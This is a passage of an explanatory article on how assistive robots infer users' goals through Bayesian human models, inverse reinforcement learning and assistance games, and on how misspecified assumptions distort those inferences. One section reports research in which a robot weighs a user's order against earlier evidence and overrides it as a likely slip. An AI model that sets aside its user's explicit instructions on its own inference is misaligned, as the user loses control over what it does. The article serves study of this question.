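# How an assistive robot's model of its user shapes what it infers

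## What is a human model, and why does an assistive robot need one?

An assistive robot is a machine that helps a person do something the person has chosen to do, such as a wheelchair-mounted arm that fetches a drink or a program that completes a half-typed command. "Robot" in this field includes software; Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) use the word for any autonomous system in *Should Robots be Obedient?* The user knows the goal, but people busy with a task are often unable or unwilling to spell out everything they want, as Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) point out in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*. The robot therefore has to infer the goal from the user's behaviour, such as a push on a joystick, the path of a hand or a short order.

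A human model is an assumption about how a user's goals produce their behaviour. It gives the probability of each action the user might take, for each goal the user might have. An assistive robot needs this model to infer the user's goal from their actions. Suppose a user pushes a joystick to the left. The push is evidence that the user wants something on the left only if people who want things on the left tend to push left. If this user pushes at random, the robot learns nothing about the goal from the push. If the user mixes up left and right, the same push is evidence that they want something on the right.

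*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) formally describes the user as a "planner", a function that takes in a reward parameter θ (a number or list of numbers that encodes what the user wants) and returns a policy, meaning a probability for every action in every situation. The robot watches the user act on this policy and tries to recover θ, which it cannot do without assuming some planner.

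### Bayes' rule for goals

The working backwards follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the robot's belief in a goal after it has seen the action. The middle term, P(action | goal), is the human model. The last term, P(goal), is the prior, which is the robot's belief in the goal before seeing the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot multiplies the two right-hand terms for each goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

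The action affects the robot's belief only through the middle term, and only if that term differs between goals. An action that is equally likely under every goal leaves the belief unchanged, however striking it looks. The prior also fixes the goal set, the list of goals that the robot considers possible. A goal with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the user does. When the user acts again, the robot reapplies the rule with its current belief as the new prior.

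### Rational and Boltzmann-rational users

To compute the middle term, the robot needs a way to score actions. The usual score is an action's value, which is the total reward the user can expect, given the goal, from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. A perfectly rational user always takes the action with the highest value, so the model gives that action a probability of 1 and every other action 0, if no other action ties with it.

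This is simple and brittle. Hands slip, and a single slip would rule out the user's true goal for good. Most researchers therefore assume a Boltzmann-rational user, who chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Here exp is the exponential function and β is the rationality level. At β = 0, the user is equally likely to choose any action. As β grows, the user's choices approach perfect rationality. Chan and colleagues call this the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. Part of its appeal is that mistakes that lose little reward are common under the model and mistakes that lose a lot are rare, which seems roughly right for people.

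Values of β can't be compared directly across papers, for two reasons. First, some authors invert β. Milli and colleagues write exp(Q/β), where Q is the value of the action, so in their paper a β near zero means a rational user and a very large β means a random one. Their standard setting of 2 corresponds to 0.5 in the convention above. Second, β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β. Liu and colleagues, for instance, found that a β of 1.05 best fit how participants in a pilot study chose their next task, but that number depends on how the study scored tasks and would not help in setting β for a joystick.

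### A cup and a pill bottle

Suppose a robot arm is between two objects, a cup to the left and a pill bottle to the right. The robot assigns equal probability to each being the user's goal. Moving toward the goal is worth 1 to the user, and moving away from it is worth 0. The user pushes left.

At β = 1, the two scores are exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(0) = 1. A user who wants the cup pushes left with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.73. A user who wants the bottle pushes left by mistake with probability 1 / 3.72, or 0.27. The even prior cancels out, and the robot's belief that the user wants the cup rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

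At β = 5, the score for the right direction is exp(5), about 148, and the score for the wrong one is 1, so the same push raises the belief to 0.99. At β = 0, both scores are 1 and the belief stays at 0.50. Whether the robot hesitates or reaches for the cup depends on β, which in many systems a designer picked before the user touched the joystick.

Further pushes in the same direction make the robot more confident, and β also sets how quickly. At β = 1, a second push to the left raises the belief to 0.88 and a third raises it to 0.95. A push to the left followed by one to the right returns it to 0.50, since the two cancel. A robot that assumes a perfectly rational user cannot handle this last case. It becomes certain of the cup after the first push, but no perfectly rational user with either goal would make both pushes. The second push therefore leaves both goals with probability zero, and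 Bayes' rule cannot rescale them to sum to one.

### What the robot does with the model

Besides inferring the user's goal, the robot can use the model to predict the user's next action, which matters when a robot arm and a person reach into the same space. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) calculate how likely the next action is under each goal, then average these probabilities, weighted by the current belief in each goal. After one push to the left at β = 1, the chance that the next push also goes left is 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.61, compared with 0.99 at β = 5.

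A robot can be confident about its user's goal and still be unsure of the user's next move. After ten pushes to the left at β = 1, the robot is almost certain that the user wants the cup, but it gives the next push only a 0.73 chance of going left because it models the user as clumsy. It could safely fetch the cup but not safely assume where the user's hand will be.

A further use is deciding how far to trust an order. Milli and colleagues study a robot that receives an order at each step and chooses whether to follow it. They prove, for a simplified setting in which each step is independent of the last and the robot has the correct human model, that the best robot follows every order if and only if the user is perfectly rational. With any other user an order is one more piece of evidence about the goal, which the robot weighs against earlier evidence and may override. Suppose the user of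 the cup-and-bottle arm pushes left three times and then right. At β = 1 the belief in the cup is still 0.88, so the robot has grounds to read the last push as a slip. (The user may of course have changed their mind and now want the pills. The model as it stands has no room for that, since it assumes one fixed goal throughout.)

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Several research fields arrived at human models in different ways. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function and an algorithm finds behaviour that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem and the first algorithms for it, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. Researchers in economics and psychology similarly infer "revealed preferences"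 from choices. Current work on eliciting preferences typically looks at single decisions, whereas IRL handles long sequences of them (AIhub, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2023).

Ng and Russell recognised that the problem has too many solutions, because a large set of reward functions will make any given behaviour optimal. One is the reward function that is zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. They proposed choosing a reward function that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives, and they described this as a heuristic.

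Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the heuristic with a probability distribution. Of all the distributions over paths that match the observed behaviour on average, they chose the one that required no further assumptions. The result is the same exponential formula applied to whole paths, so two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with more reward is exponentially more likely. To learn what drivers dislike about a route, they fitted the model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Given the start and end of a trip the model had not seen, its most likely route covered at least 90% of the driver's actual distance in 53% of cases, compared with 43% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

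The same paper warns that "Boltzmann-rational" can describe two different users. For example, three equally good routes might lead from A to B, with one branching off at the first junction and the other two sharing a road before they split. A user who chooses a whole route at once takes each with probability one third, while a user who chooses at every junction takes the first route with probability one half and each of the others with probability one quarter. Ziebart and colleagues argue for modelling the choice as one between whole routes, because under the junction-by-junction model the best behaviour need not be the most probable. On the taxi data, the whole-route model had a modest advantage over the junction-by-junction model, which reached 50% on the measure above. By 2022, a later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, had become the most popular formulation (Gleave and Toyer, *A Primer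 on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

### Goal inference

Often the robot only has to decide which of a few known goals the user has, which doesn't require a full reward function. Ziebart and colleagues also did this, applying Bayes' theorem to a partly completed taxi ride to guess which of five places the driver was heading for. The fullest early account comes from cognitive science, where Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) proposed in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* that people infer each other's goals by inverting a model of rational planning. Their 2009 paper tested the proposal in three experiments.

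In the first, 16 participants watched a dot move through a maze with three goals, A, B and C. When the animation paused partway, they rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings depended on which other routes the dot could have taken. When the dot went around a solid wall, participants thought A and B were about equally likely, since the route suited both. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B and the dot still went around, they rated B as less likely. The predictions of a model that combined Boltzmann-rational planning with a small chance that the goal would change had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' ratings.

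That figure should be read alongside the 0.96 reached by a crude rule, "the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards". The crude rule failed in a smaller group of trials, where the latest steps were ambiguous but the earlier path was not, and the case for the fuller model rests on those trials. The researchers drew the dots' paths themselves, so the results are good evidence about how people interpret behaviour but little evidence about whether people behave in a Boltzmann-rational way.

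When Baker and colleagues modeled the dot as having a single fixed goal, the best-fitting β was 0.5. When they allowed the goal to change, the best-fitting β was 2. The paths were the same, but the fixed-goal model could explain detours only as noise, so fitting them required a lower β. A low fitted β may therefore mean that the user is unreliable or that the robot's list of goals is incomplete.

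Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot. Participants shared a set of on-screen tasks with a virtual partner. They chose a task by clicking on it, and the software then drew their figure's path, so the partner had only artificial motion to observe. One version of the partner stuck to its first plan, another replanned after the participant had reached a task, and a third used Bayes' rule and a Boltzmann-rational model to guess the task while the participant's figure was still on its way. Participants finished faster with the third version and preferred it, even though its guesses were sometimes wrong. Shared autonomy, in which the machine's motion combines the user's input with help towards an inferred goal, builds on the same kind of inference.

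### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to build a helpful robot. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that learns the user's reward function and adopts it as its own will want coffee after watching someone get their morning cup, when it should want the person to have coffee. The second is that IRL assumes the user does the task efficiently, as if no robot were there, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would slow down, explain, and show where the spare coffee is.

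An assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which only the human observes. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it sees what the human does. The players need no separate instruction to teach or learn, because both get more reward if the robot finds out what the human wants.

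An example from the paper, with some arithmetic added, shows why a user would depart from efficient behaviour. A user and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the user and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The user goes first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the user very slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

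A user who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is above 0.5, takes the average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to this user. If the user instead makes one of each, the user gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that θ is 0.5, even if it expects efficient behaviour. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of about 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as an expert in isolation is not, in general, the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects the user to act that way.

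Later papers built on this incentive. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) frames the user as someone with a reason to "behave informatively". *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares the approaches on a simulated cooking task and reports that the robot learns faster when the user behaves instructively. These gains are conditional, because the optimal pair of strategies in an assistance game is the best that the two players could do if they could coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. Real users and robots don't coordinate in advance like this, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a working system would have to deal with the resulting uncertainty.

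### Watching, acting and being watched

The approaches use much the same mathematics and differ in what they take the situation to be.

| Approach | What the robot infers | What the robot does meanwhile | What the user knows, according to the human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL | A reward function | Watches, and acts later if at all | Nothing about the robot |
| Goal inference | One goal from a list | Watches, or helps while it is still guessing | Usually nothing about the robot |
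| Assistance game | The reward parameter θ | Acts alongside the user | That the robot is learning |

The middle row is a problem for assistive robots because users can see the robot helping while it guesses, and they will react to it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the human model used only the distance between the participant's figure and each task, as though the partner were absent, but participants noticed how the partner behaved and had firm opinions about it. The mismatch did little harm in that study. It could do more when a user exaggerates a movement to get a point across, since a robot that expects efficient movement will interpret the exaggerated movement as an efficient one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tell designers to expect this kind of exaggeration from users.

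## Which assumptions about the user can be wrong, and what does the robot then infer?

Later actions tend to correct the random slips that the rationality level β allows for, but not mistakes with a consistent cause. If the user of the cup-and-bottle arm thinks the joystick works the other way round, each further push makes the robot more confident in the wrong object.

A human model contains several assumptions besides β, and when one of them is false, the robot tends to explain the user's behaviour with a goal the user doesn't have. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that a robot can misunderstand a person's available actions, information, and long-term plans. They expected there were other things a robot could misunderstand, and other papers have identified some. The table lists six assumptions and shows where each one enters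 the robot's calculation.

| Assumption | What a simple human model takes for granted | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The user could have taken any action the robot can think of | The list of actions that share out the probability |
| Foresight | The user plans to the end of the task | The value of each action |
| Beliefs | The user knows what each action does | The value of each action |
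| Teaching | The user is only doing the task | The value of each action |
| Information | The user saw what the robot's records show | The situation in which the robot scores the action |
| Goal set | The user's goal is on the robot's list | The prior |

### Options the user did not have

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop that sells two packets of peanuts. One is cheap and plain and contains more peanuts, and the other is expensive and flashy. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

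The choice set is the list of actions that the robot believes the user could have taken or noticed. It sits in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, written out in full:

P(choice | goal) = exp(β × value of the choice) / sum of exp(β × value) over the choice set

Suppose, as in the cup-and-bottle example, that β = 1 and that the packet a shopper prefers is worth 1 to them and the other 0. If the robot's choice set includes both packets, one purchase of the flashy packet raises its belief that the shopper likes flashy packaging from 0.50 to 0.73, and five purchases raise it to 0.99. If the choice set includes only the flashy packet, the purchase has a probability of 1 under both goals, so the robot's belief correctly stays at 0.50.

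Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the robot's list of the user's options differs from the real one, and by whether the user could have taken the best option across both lists. They leave out cases where the user does something that isn't on the robot's list. The robot can detect those cases and fall back on a safe default.

The experiment simulated users crossing four grids with patches of lava. The robot was given the goal's value, 2, but had to infer how the user felt about lava and time spent on the grid. Each simulated user gave the best demonstration on their own list. The robot then learned from that demonstration twice, once with the user's real list and once with a wrong one. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong list, so a negative figure means the wrong list helped. Each class had 24 trials.

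| Class | The robot's list | Could the user have taken the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of the user's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Has all of the user's options and extra ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves some out and has extra ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Has all of the user's options and extra ones | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves some out and has extra ones | No | 2.059 |

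The median regret was zero in every class, so most of the errors didn't change what the robot did. The high average for B3 comes from a few trials with very high regret, the worst of which reached 24.7. In the other classes that Freedman and colleagues ran with an imperfect overlap or a missing best option, no trial had a regret above about 1.6.

B3 is so much worse because the user's choice can be the worst item on the robot's list. Suppose a user can show only two paths, both long and through lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contains this path and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the path the user rejected. The robot infers that the user wants a long walk through as much lava as possible, which is the opposite of the truth. If the list had included the rejected path, the robot would have had some evidence that the user dislikes lava.

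Freedman and colleagues also prove that the average regret is zero under two conditions. The user must make the same choice from their actual list as from the list the robot assumes, and any two lists must be equally likely to occur with those roles swapped. Swapping the lists then turns a loss into an equal gain. The result does not apply if the errors all run in one direction, as they would if a robot overestimated every user.

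The lists in these trials were random, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. They also ran one case with a plausible human bias, in which the user considered only paths that end at the goal, because "goal" suggests an end point. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the user showed a long path through lava instead. The robot assumed the user had considered and rejected the best path, and it lost 0.666 as a result.

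### Comparing a demonstration with easier ones

Users of assistive robots often cannot show what they want. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright. The arm has many joints, and even the person's best attempt spills three quarters of the cup. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) traditionally assumes that the user could have chosen any path the robot could follow, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still treats a demonstration from a perfectly reliable user as preferred to any alternative path. On that assumption, the robot would infer that the user could have spilled nothing but chose to spill most of the coffee.

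As an illustration, suppose the robot considers two possible goals for the user, keeping the coffee in the cup and pouring it out, each with a value proportional to the share of coffee kept or poured. Its choice set contains paths that spill 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the coffee. At β = 1, one demonstration that spills 75% raises the robot's belief that the user wants to pour the coffee out from 0.50 to 0.62, and five raise it to 0.92. If the choice set contains only the paths this user can carry out, which spill 75% or 100%, the same five demonstrations lower that belief from 0.50 to 0.22, because the user took the path that spills less.

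Jonnavittula and Losey compare the worst cases of overestimating and underestimating the user's options, assuming a perfectly rational user. A robot that overestimates the options can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them can at worst learn nothing. It learns nothing if it assumes the user has only one option, because that option is then the best choice under every reward. They argue that the robot should err toward assuming too few options.

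The robot still needs some alternatives to compare with the demonstration. It can't simply wait for the user to show them, because a user who is trying to do well rarely demonstrates bad options. With two options and β = 5, the chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives from the demonstration itself, in three ways:

- They add small random deformations, as if the user's hand had slipped.
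- They look for a similar path that needs fewer joystick commands.
- They look for a similar path on which the commands change less often.

A user who managed the demonstration could probably have managed the alternatives too. If the alternatives spill more coffee, the robot infers that the user was trying to keep the cup upright, and can then hold the cup straighter than the user did.

Ten students tested the method on a real arm, giving three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks, and each task had a built-in handicap. In one, participants had to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle that the arm could clear only by rotating, but they could control only the gripper's position. In another, they stacked a marker while the software added noise to the arm's motion. In the third, moving the arm across the table also tilted the coffee cup. When the robot assumed that users could demonstrate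 anything, it learned to copy their flawed demonstrations. A robot that used only the random deformations also failed to recover what participants meant. The full method gave the most accurate rewards and the lowest regret, and participants rated it higher than both alternatives.

This evidence is encouraging, but the study was small and its tasks favoured the method, since every participant wanted something better than they could show. The method assumes that each demonstration is close to the best the user can do, so if someone tilted the cup slightly on purpose, perhaps to drink more easily, the robot would straighten it. The researchers also note that the procedure for generating alternatives needs tuning, possibly for each new setting.

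Freedman and colleagues give the opposite advice: err towards a long list, because including everything the user could do avoids the B3 disasters. Their figures help to reconcile the two recommendations. A long list did no harm on average when the user could have taken the best option on it, but mean regret was 0.228 when the user couldn't, and people who struggle with a joystick often can't. A short list was almost harmless, with a mean regret of 0.04, as long as it contained only things the user could have done. If it wrongly includes something better than the user could manage, it falls into B3. For users with limited control, the short list therefore looks like the better choice, but only if the generated alternatives really are easier.

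The teams also disagree about how leaving out options affects the robot's confidence. Freedman and colleagues found that it tended to make the robot overconfident, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey found that it made the robot too cautious, both in their proof and in simulations with imperfect users. A designer can't yet assume that either kind of error will leave the robot suitably unsure.

### How far ahead the user plans

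A short-sighted user takes a small reward nearby over a larger one far away because they give distant rewards little weight. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) includes a grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and 20 in another, and a penalty of 2 for each step that doesn't reach a reward. The simulated user's foresight depends on a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a low discount factor, the user goes to the closest reward whatever its size, while with a high one, the user goes to the large reward however far away it is.

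Suppose that the user is one step from the small reward and five steps from the large one, and collects either of them once, on arrival. With a discount factor of 0.9, the large reward is worth about 6.2 after subtracting the penalty for the walk, so a far-sighted user goes for it. With a discount factor of 0.1, it is worth about −2.2, so the user takes the small reward. A robot that sees this second choice but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and perfect rationality concludes that the large reward is worth at most about 13.5 to this user. But the choice is almost no evidence of the large reward's value, because a user with a discount factor of 0.1 would pass up even a reward of 40,000 at that distance.

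People can also plan inconsistently over time. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to write a tedious paper and does it on the last. A rational person would write it on the first day or not at all, because waiting brings no benefit. After watching her relax for six days, a robot that assumes a noisily rational user is very confident that the paper matters less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finally writes it, the robot infers that her behaviour was mostly noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it started. A robot that allows for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

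A robot can also underestimate how far ahead a person plans. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time, so a robot that judges models by their predictions has little reason to reject it.

A robot can also make related errors when it learns from the results of behaviour it didn't see. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes a robot that infers what a person wants from how they left a room. If the robot assumes the person had time for only one or two actions, it stays unsure what they wanted, because so few actions could have served many goals. If it assumes they had more time than they did, it still tends to learn what it should avoid doing, but it can misjudge their other preferences.

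A user's short-sightedness misleads the robot only when the robot doesn't know about it. In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, drivers who planned three or five steps ahead behaved differently under different rewards, whereas drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever the reward. A robot that knew the planning horizon therefore learned more about the reward from the short-sighted drivers. But a robot that assumes a single shorter horizon may still be wrong, because people look further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) reports that a model with variable foresight came closer to participants' behaviour than standard inverse reinforcement learning on two simulated road tasks, although on one of them the estimated change in foresight varied considerably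 between training runs.

### What the user thinks the controls do

A user can want the right thing, plan well and still act on a false idea of what their actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, call this idea the user's internal dynamics. They asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The players often crashed and seemed to play as though gravity were weaker than it was. A robot that assumes they understood the game's physics may well infer that they were rewarded for hitting the ground hard, because that reward best fits their behaviour.

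The players' survey answers also suggest that the controls responded to their inputs, but not in the way they intended. On a seven-point scale, they rated "My actions were carried out" 4.83 on average and "My intended actions were carried out" only 2.75. In a separate simulation, Reddy and colleagues confirmed that standard IRL learned the wrong rewards from users with false internal dynamics. It could recover accurate rewards with a model of those beliefs, which they estimated from the users' actions on tasks with known goals.

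A robot may also wrongly assume that its user knows how likely an action is to go wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulates users with an "illusion of control", who underestimate how often chance will send them somewhere they didn't intend to go. Such a user might steer a wheelchair close to a kerb, confident that it won't slip. A robot that knows the real chance of slipping, and assumes the user does too, would infer that the user doesn't much mind falling off.

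The way a robot asks for feedback can reduce its dependence on these beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers two simulated people who want a robot to reach the same place, one of whom wrongly thinks the robot can move through walls. Each compares pairs of short path segments. The person with the false belief may favour a segment that stops at a wall just short of the destination, and a robot that counts only the reward within each segment would infer that this person likes that spot. If the robot instead assumes that people also count the reward they expect after the segment, it can recover the same reward from both sets of choices. The simulated people chose exactly as this model assumes, so the result shows that a robot can separate goals from beliefs in principle, but not that it could do so with real people's answers.

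A user's beliefs about the controls also improve with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a robot watching someone who is still learning the task. The person's early mistakes reflect inexperience, and a robot that treats them as near-optimal will build them into the goal it infers. The paper proves that the robot can still infer the reward under some models of the learner, and that no such guarantee is possible under others.

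### Whether the user is teaching

As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed, a user who knows that the robot is learning has a reason to behave less efficiently. The robot then has to decide whether the user is doing the task or demonstrating it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistaken assumption is worse. They call a user literal if the user simply does the task, and pedagogic if the user chooses actions that inform the robot. They also call a robot literal or pedagogic, according to which kind of user it expects.

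Suppose a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed, and it sees a user take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal user is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic user always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Starting from an even prior, a robot that assumes a literal user raises its belief that grass is forbidden to two thirds. A robot that assumes a pedagogic user becomes certain of it, because a teacher would have taken the grass if they could. If the user was only walking home, this second robot may be certain of something false. Assuming a literal user when the user is pedagogic is a milder mistake, because it leaves the robot less sure than it could be.

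Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds in any task where the user and the robot share the same reward. Writing U(user, robot) for the reward that a pair achieves:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

Each inequality follows from a definition. The pedagogic robot is defined as the best partner for a pedagogic user, and the literal robot as the best partner for a literal user, so replacing either with the other cannot help. Teaching a literal robot works at least as well as ignoring it, or it would not count as teaching. A literal robot with a pedagogic user therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal user. The proof doesn't show how large the gaps are, and it assumes that users fit these descriptions.

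To study real people, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours could be safe or take away 2 points, so a robot had eight possible reward functions to choose between. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others also earned money for the points of a learner who would see their demonstration. This second group tended to visit more of the safe colours and loop over safe tiles.

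As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people was significantly less accurate than the literal robot with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot even when people were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot's well-regarded cognitive model of teaching did not make it more accurate, even with parameters chosen to match this kind of data.

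Part of the reason is that not everyone who means to teach does so. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the participants who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model fit better for just 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture can't be the whole explanation, since the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation. Real teachers must also depart from the pedagogic model in ways nobody has identified, and those departures reduce the literal robot's accuracy less.

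A human model that predicts teachers more accurately won't necessarily fix the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan tried a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. It predicted people's actions far better, but the robot's guesses about the reward didn't improve. They also give an example in which better prediction leads to worse inference. In a version of that example with the cup and the pill bottle, a robot has records of nine pushes. When people wanted the cup, they pushed left twice and straight ahead once. When they wanted the pills, they pushed straight ahead twice and right four times.

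Model A says that people who want the pills push ahead a third of the time and right two thirds of the time, which matches the records exactly. Model B has these two figures the wrong way round. The models agree about the cup, with two thirds of pushes going left and the rest ahead. Model A makes the recorded pushes four times as probable as Model B does. But when someone pushes ahead, Model A considers the two goals equally likely, whereas Model B gives the pills a probability of two thirds. Two of the three people who pushed ahead did want the pills. Over all nine pushes, the combined probability of the correct goals is 0.125 under Model A and 0.148 under Model B. (The paper prints one factor of 2/3 too many for Model B, which would reverse the result.)

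Model B does better because its error happens to cancel an error in the robot's prior. The prior is even, but six of the nine pushes came from people who wanted the pills. With a prior that reflected this, Model A would have inferred the goals better as well. The example is still a fair warning, because a robot's prior is rarely right, and improving one part of a model can expose a mistake in another.

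### What the user saw

The user may have known less than the robot thinks. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone walks to a cafe that has already closed. A robot that assumes they knew it was closed concludes that they wanted a walk. In another example, a person keeps forgetting their passwords, and a robot watching their key presses infers that they like resetting passwords.

The user may also have known something the robot didn't. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who always give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the records omit blood pressure. Standard IRL infers that Treatment B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. Similarly, if an assistive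 robot's camera couldn't detect that the nearest cup was dirty, the robot would interpret the user's reach for a farther cup as a mistake or as a preference for that part of the shelf.

The records alone can't show whether the doctors erred or the data are incomplete. Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors and ask how much information would have to be missing from the records for the doctors' decisions to make sense. Their method first runs ordinary IRL on the records to find a single reward function for all patients. It then keeps that function fixed and adds a separate adjustment for each patient to make the recorded actions look close to optimal, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments as small as possible. The average size of the adjustments is the estimate of how much information is missing.

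They tested this on simulated navigation tasks, where they knew which facts were hidden. In one task, a hidden yes-or-no fact determined whether the user turned left or right at a junction. Ordinary IRL predicted 67.9% of actions around the junction correctly, and the adjusted version predicted 99.6%. The average adjustment was 1.2 in this task and 1.1 in a task where one hidden fact determined two turns. It rose to 2.7 when two separate facts were hidden.

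They then applied the method to intensive care records of treatment for low blood pressure. With all the recorded measurements, ordinary IRL matched 63% of the clinicians' actions and the adjusted version matched 89%, with an average adjustment of 5.63. When the researchers hid everything except the time, the average adjustment rose to 13.66. It was still 13.56 when they restored only measurements that had little bearing on treatment. The size of the adjustment therefore seems to depend on how much decision-relevant information is available, not on the number of measurements.

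Nobody knows how much information is missing from the intensive care records. The method can't distinguish a doctor who noticed something at the bedside from one who made a poor decision, because both require an adjustment. But it does let a designer consider that an unexpected choice may reflect information the robot lacks rather than a mistake by the user. A robot that treats such choices as noise will fit a lower β and give less weight to the user's later actions, when it might be better to supply the missing information, for example by adding a second camera.

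### Goals missing from the robot's list

The discussion so far assumes that the user's true goal is in the goal set. If it isn't, Bayes' rule still divides all of the robot's belief among the goals in the set. Freedman and colleagues count this omission among the known kinds of misspecification, citing work by Bobu and colleagues (2020) on robots that learn from demonstrations and physical corrections.

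Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup of water to the user by a four-step path over a laptop or a six-step path around it. The user guides the arm along the longer path to protect the laptop. The robot considers only two possible goals, neither of which involves the laptop: a preference for short paths, with a reward of −1 per step, and a preference for long paths, with a reward of +1 per step. At β = 1, a user who prefers short paths would choose the longer path with probability 0.12, and a user who prefers long paths would choose it with probability 0.88. If the robot initially considers both preferences equally likely, it will now assign probability 0.88 to the user preferring long paths, and it will take the longer path even when the table is empty.

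A designer might try to prevent this by removing the preference for long paths from the goals the robot considers, since such a preference seems absurd. That leaves only one possible goal, so the user's correction cannot change which goal the robot infers. If the robot also estimates β, it will infer that the user is bad at choosing short paths, even though the user chose the right path for a reason the robot cannot represent.

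## How far off is the inferred goal when the human model is slightly wrong?

No model of a user will ever be perfect, so it matters how much errors in the model affect the inferred goal. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the goal, designers can improve their robots by gradually improving their models. But a robot could fail badly even with a model that predicts its user well if a tiny error can reverse the inferred goal. Researchers have proved results that support each possibility.

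### Biased users from one formula

Chan and colleagues wanted to compare many biases on equal terms. Real people were no use for this, because they have several biases at once and nobody knows their true rewards, so the researchers simulated their users. They began with the Bellman update, the standard formula for working out how valuable it is to be in a given situation:
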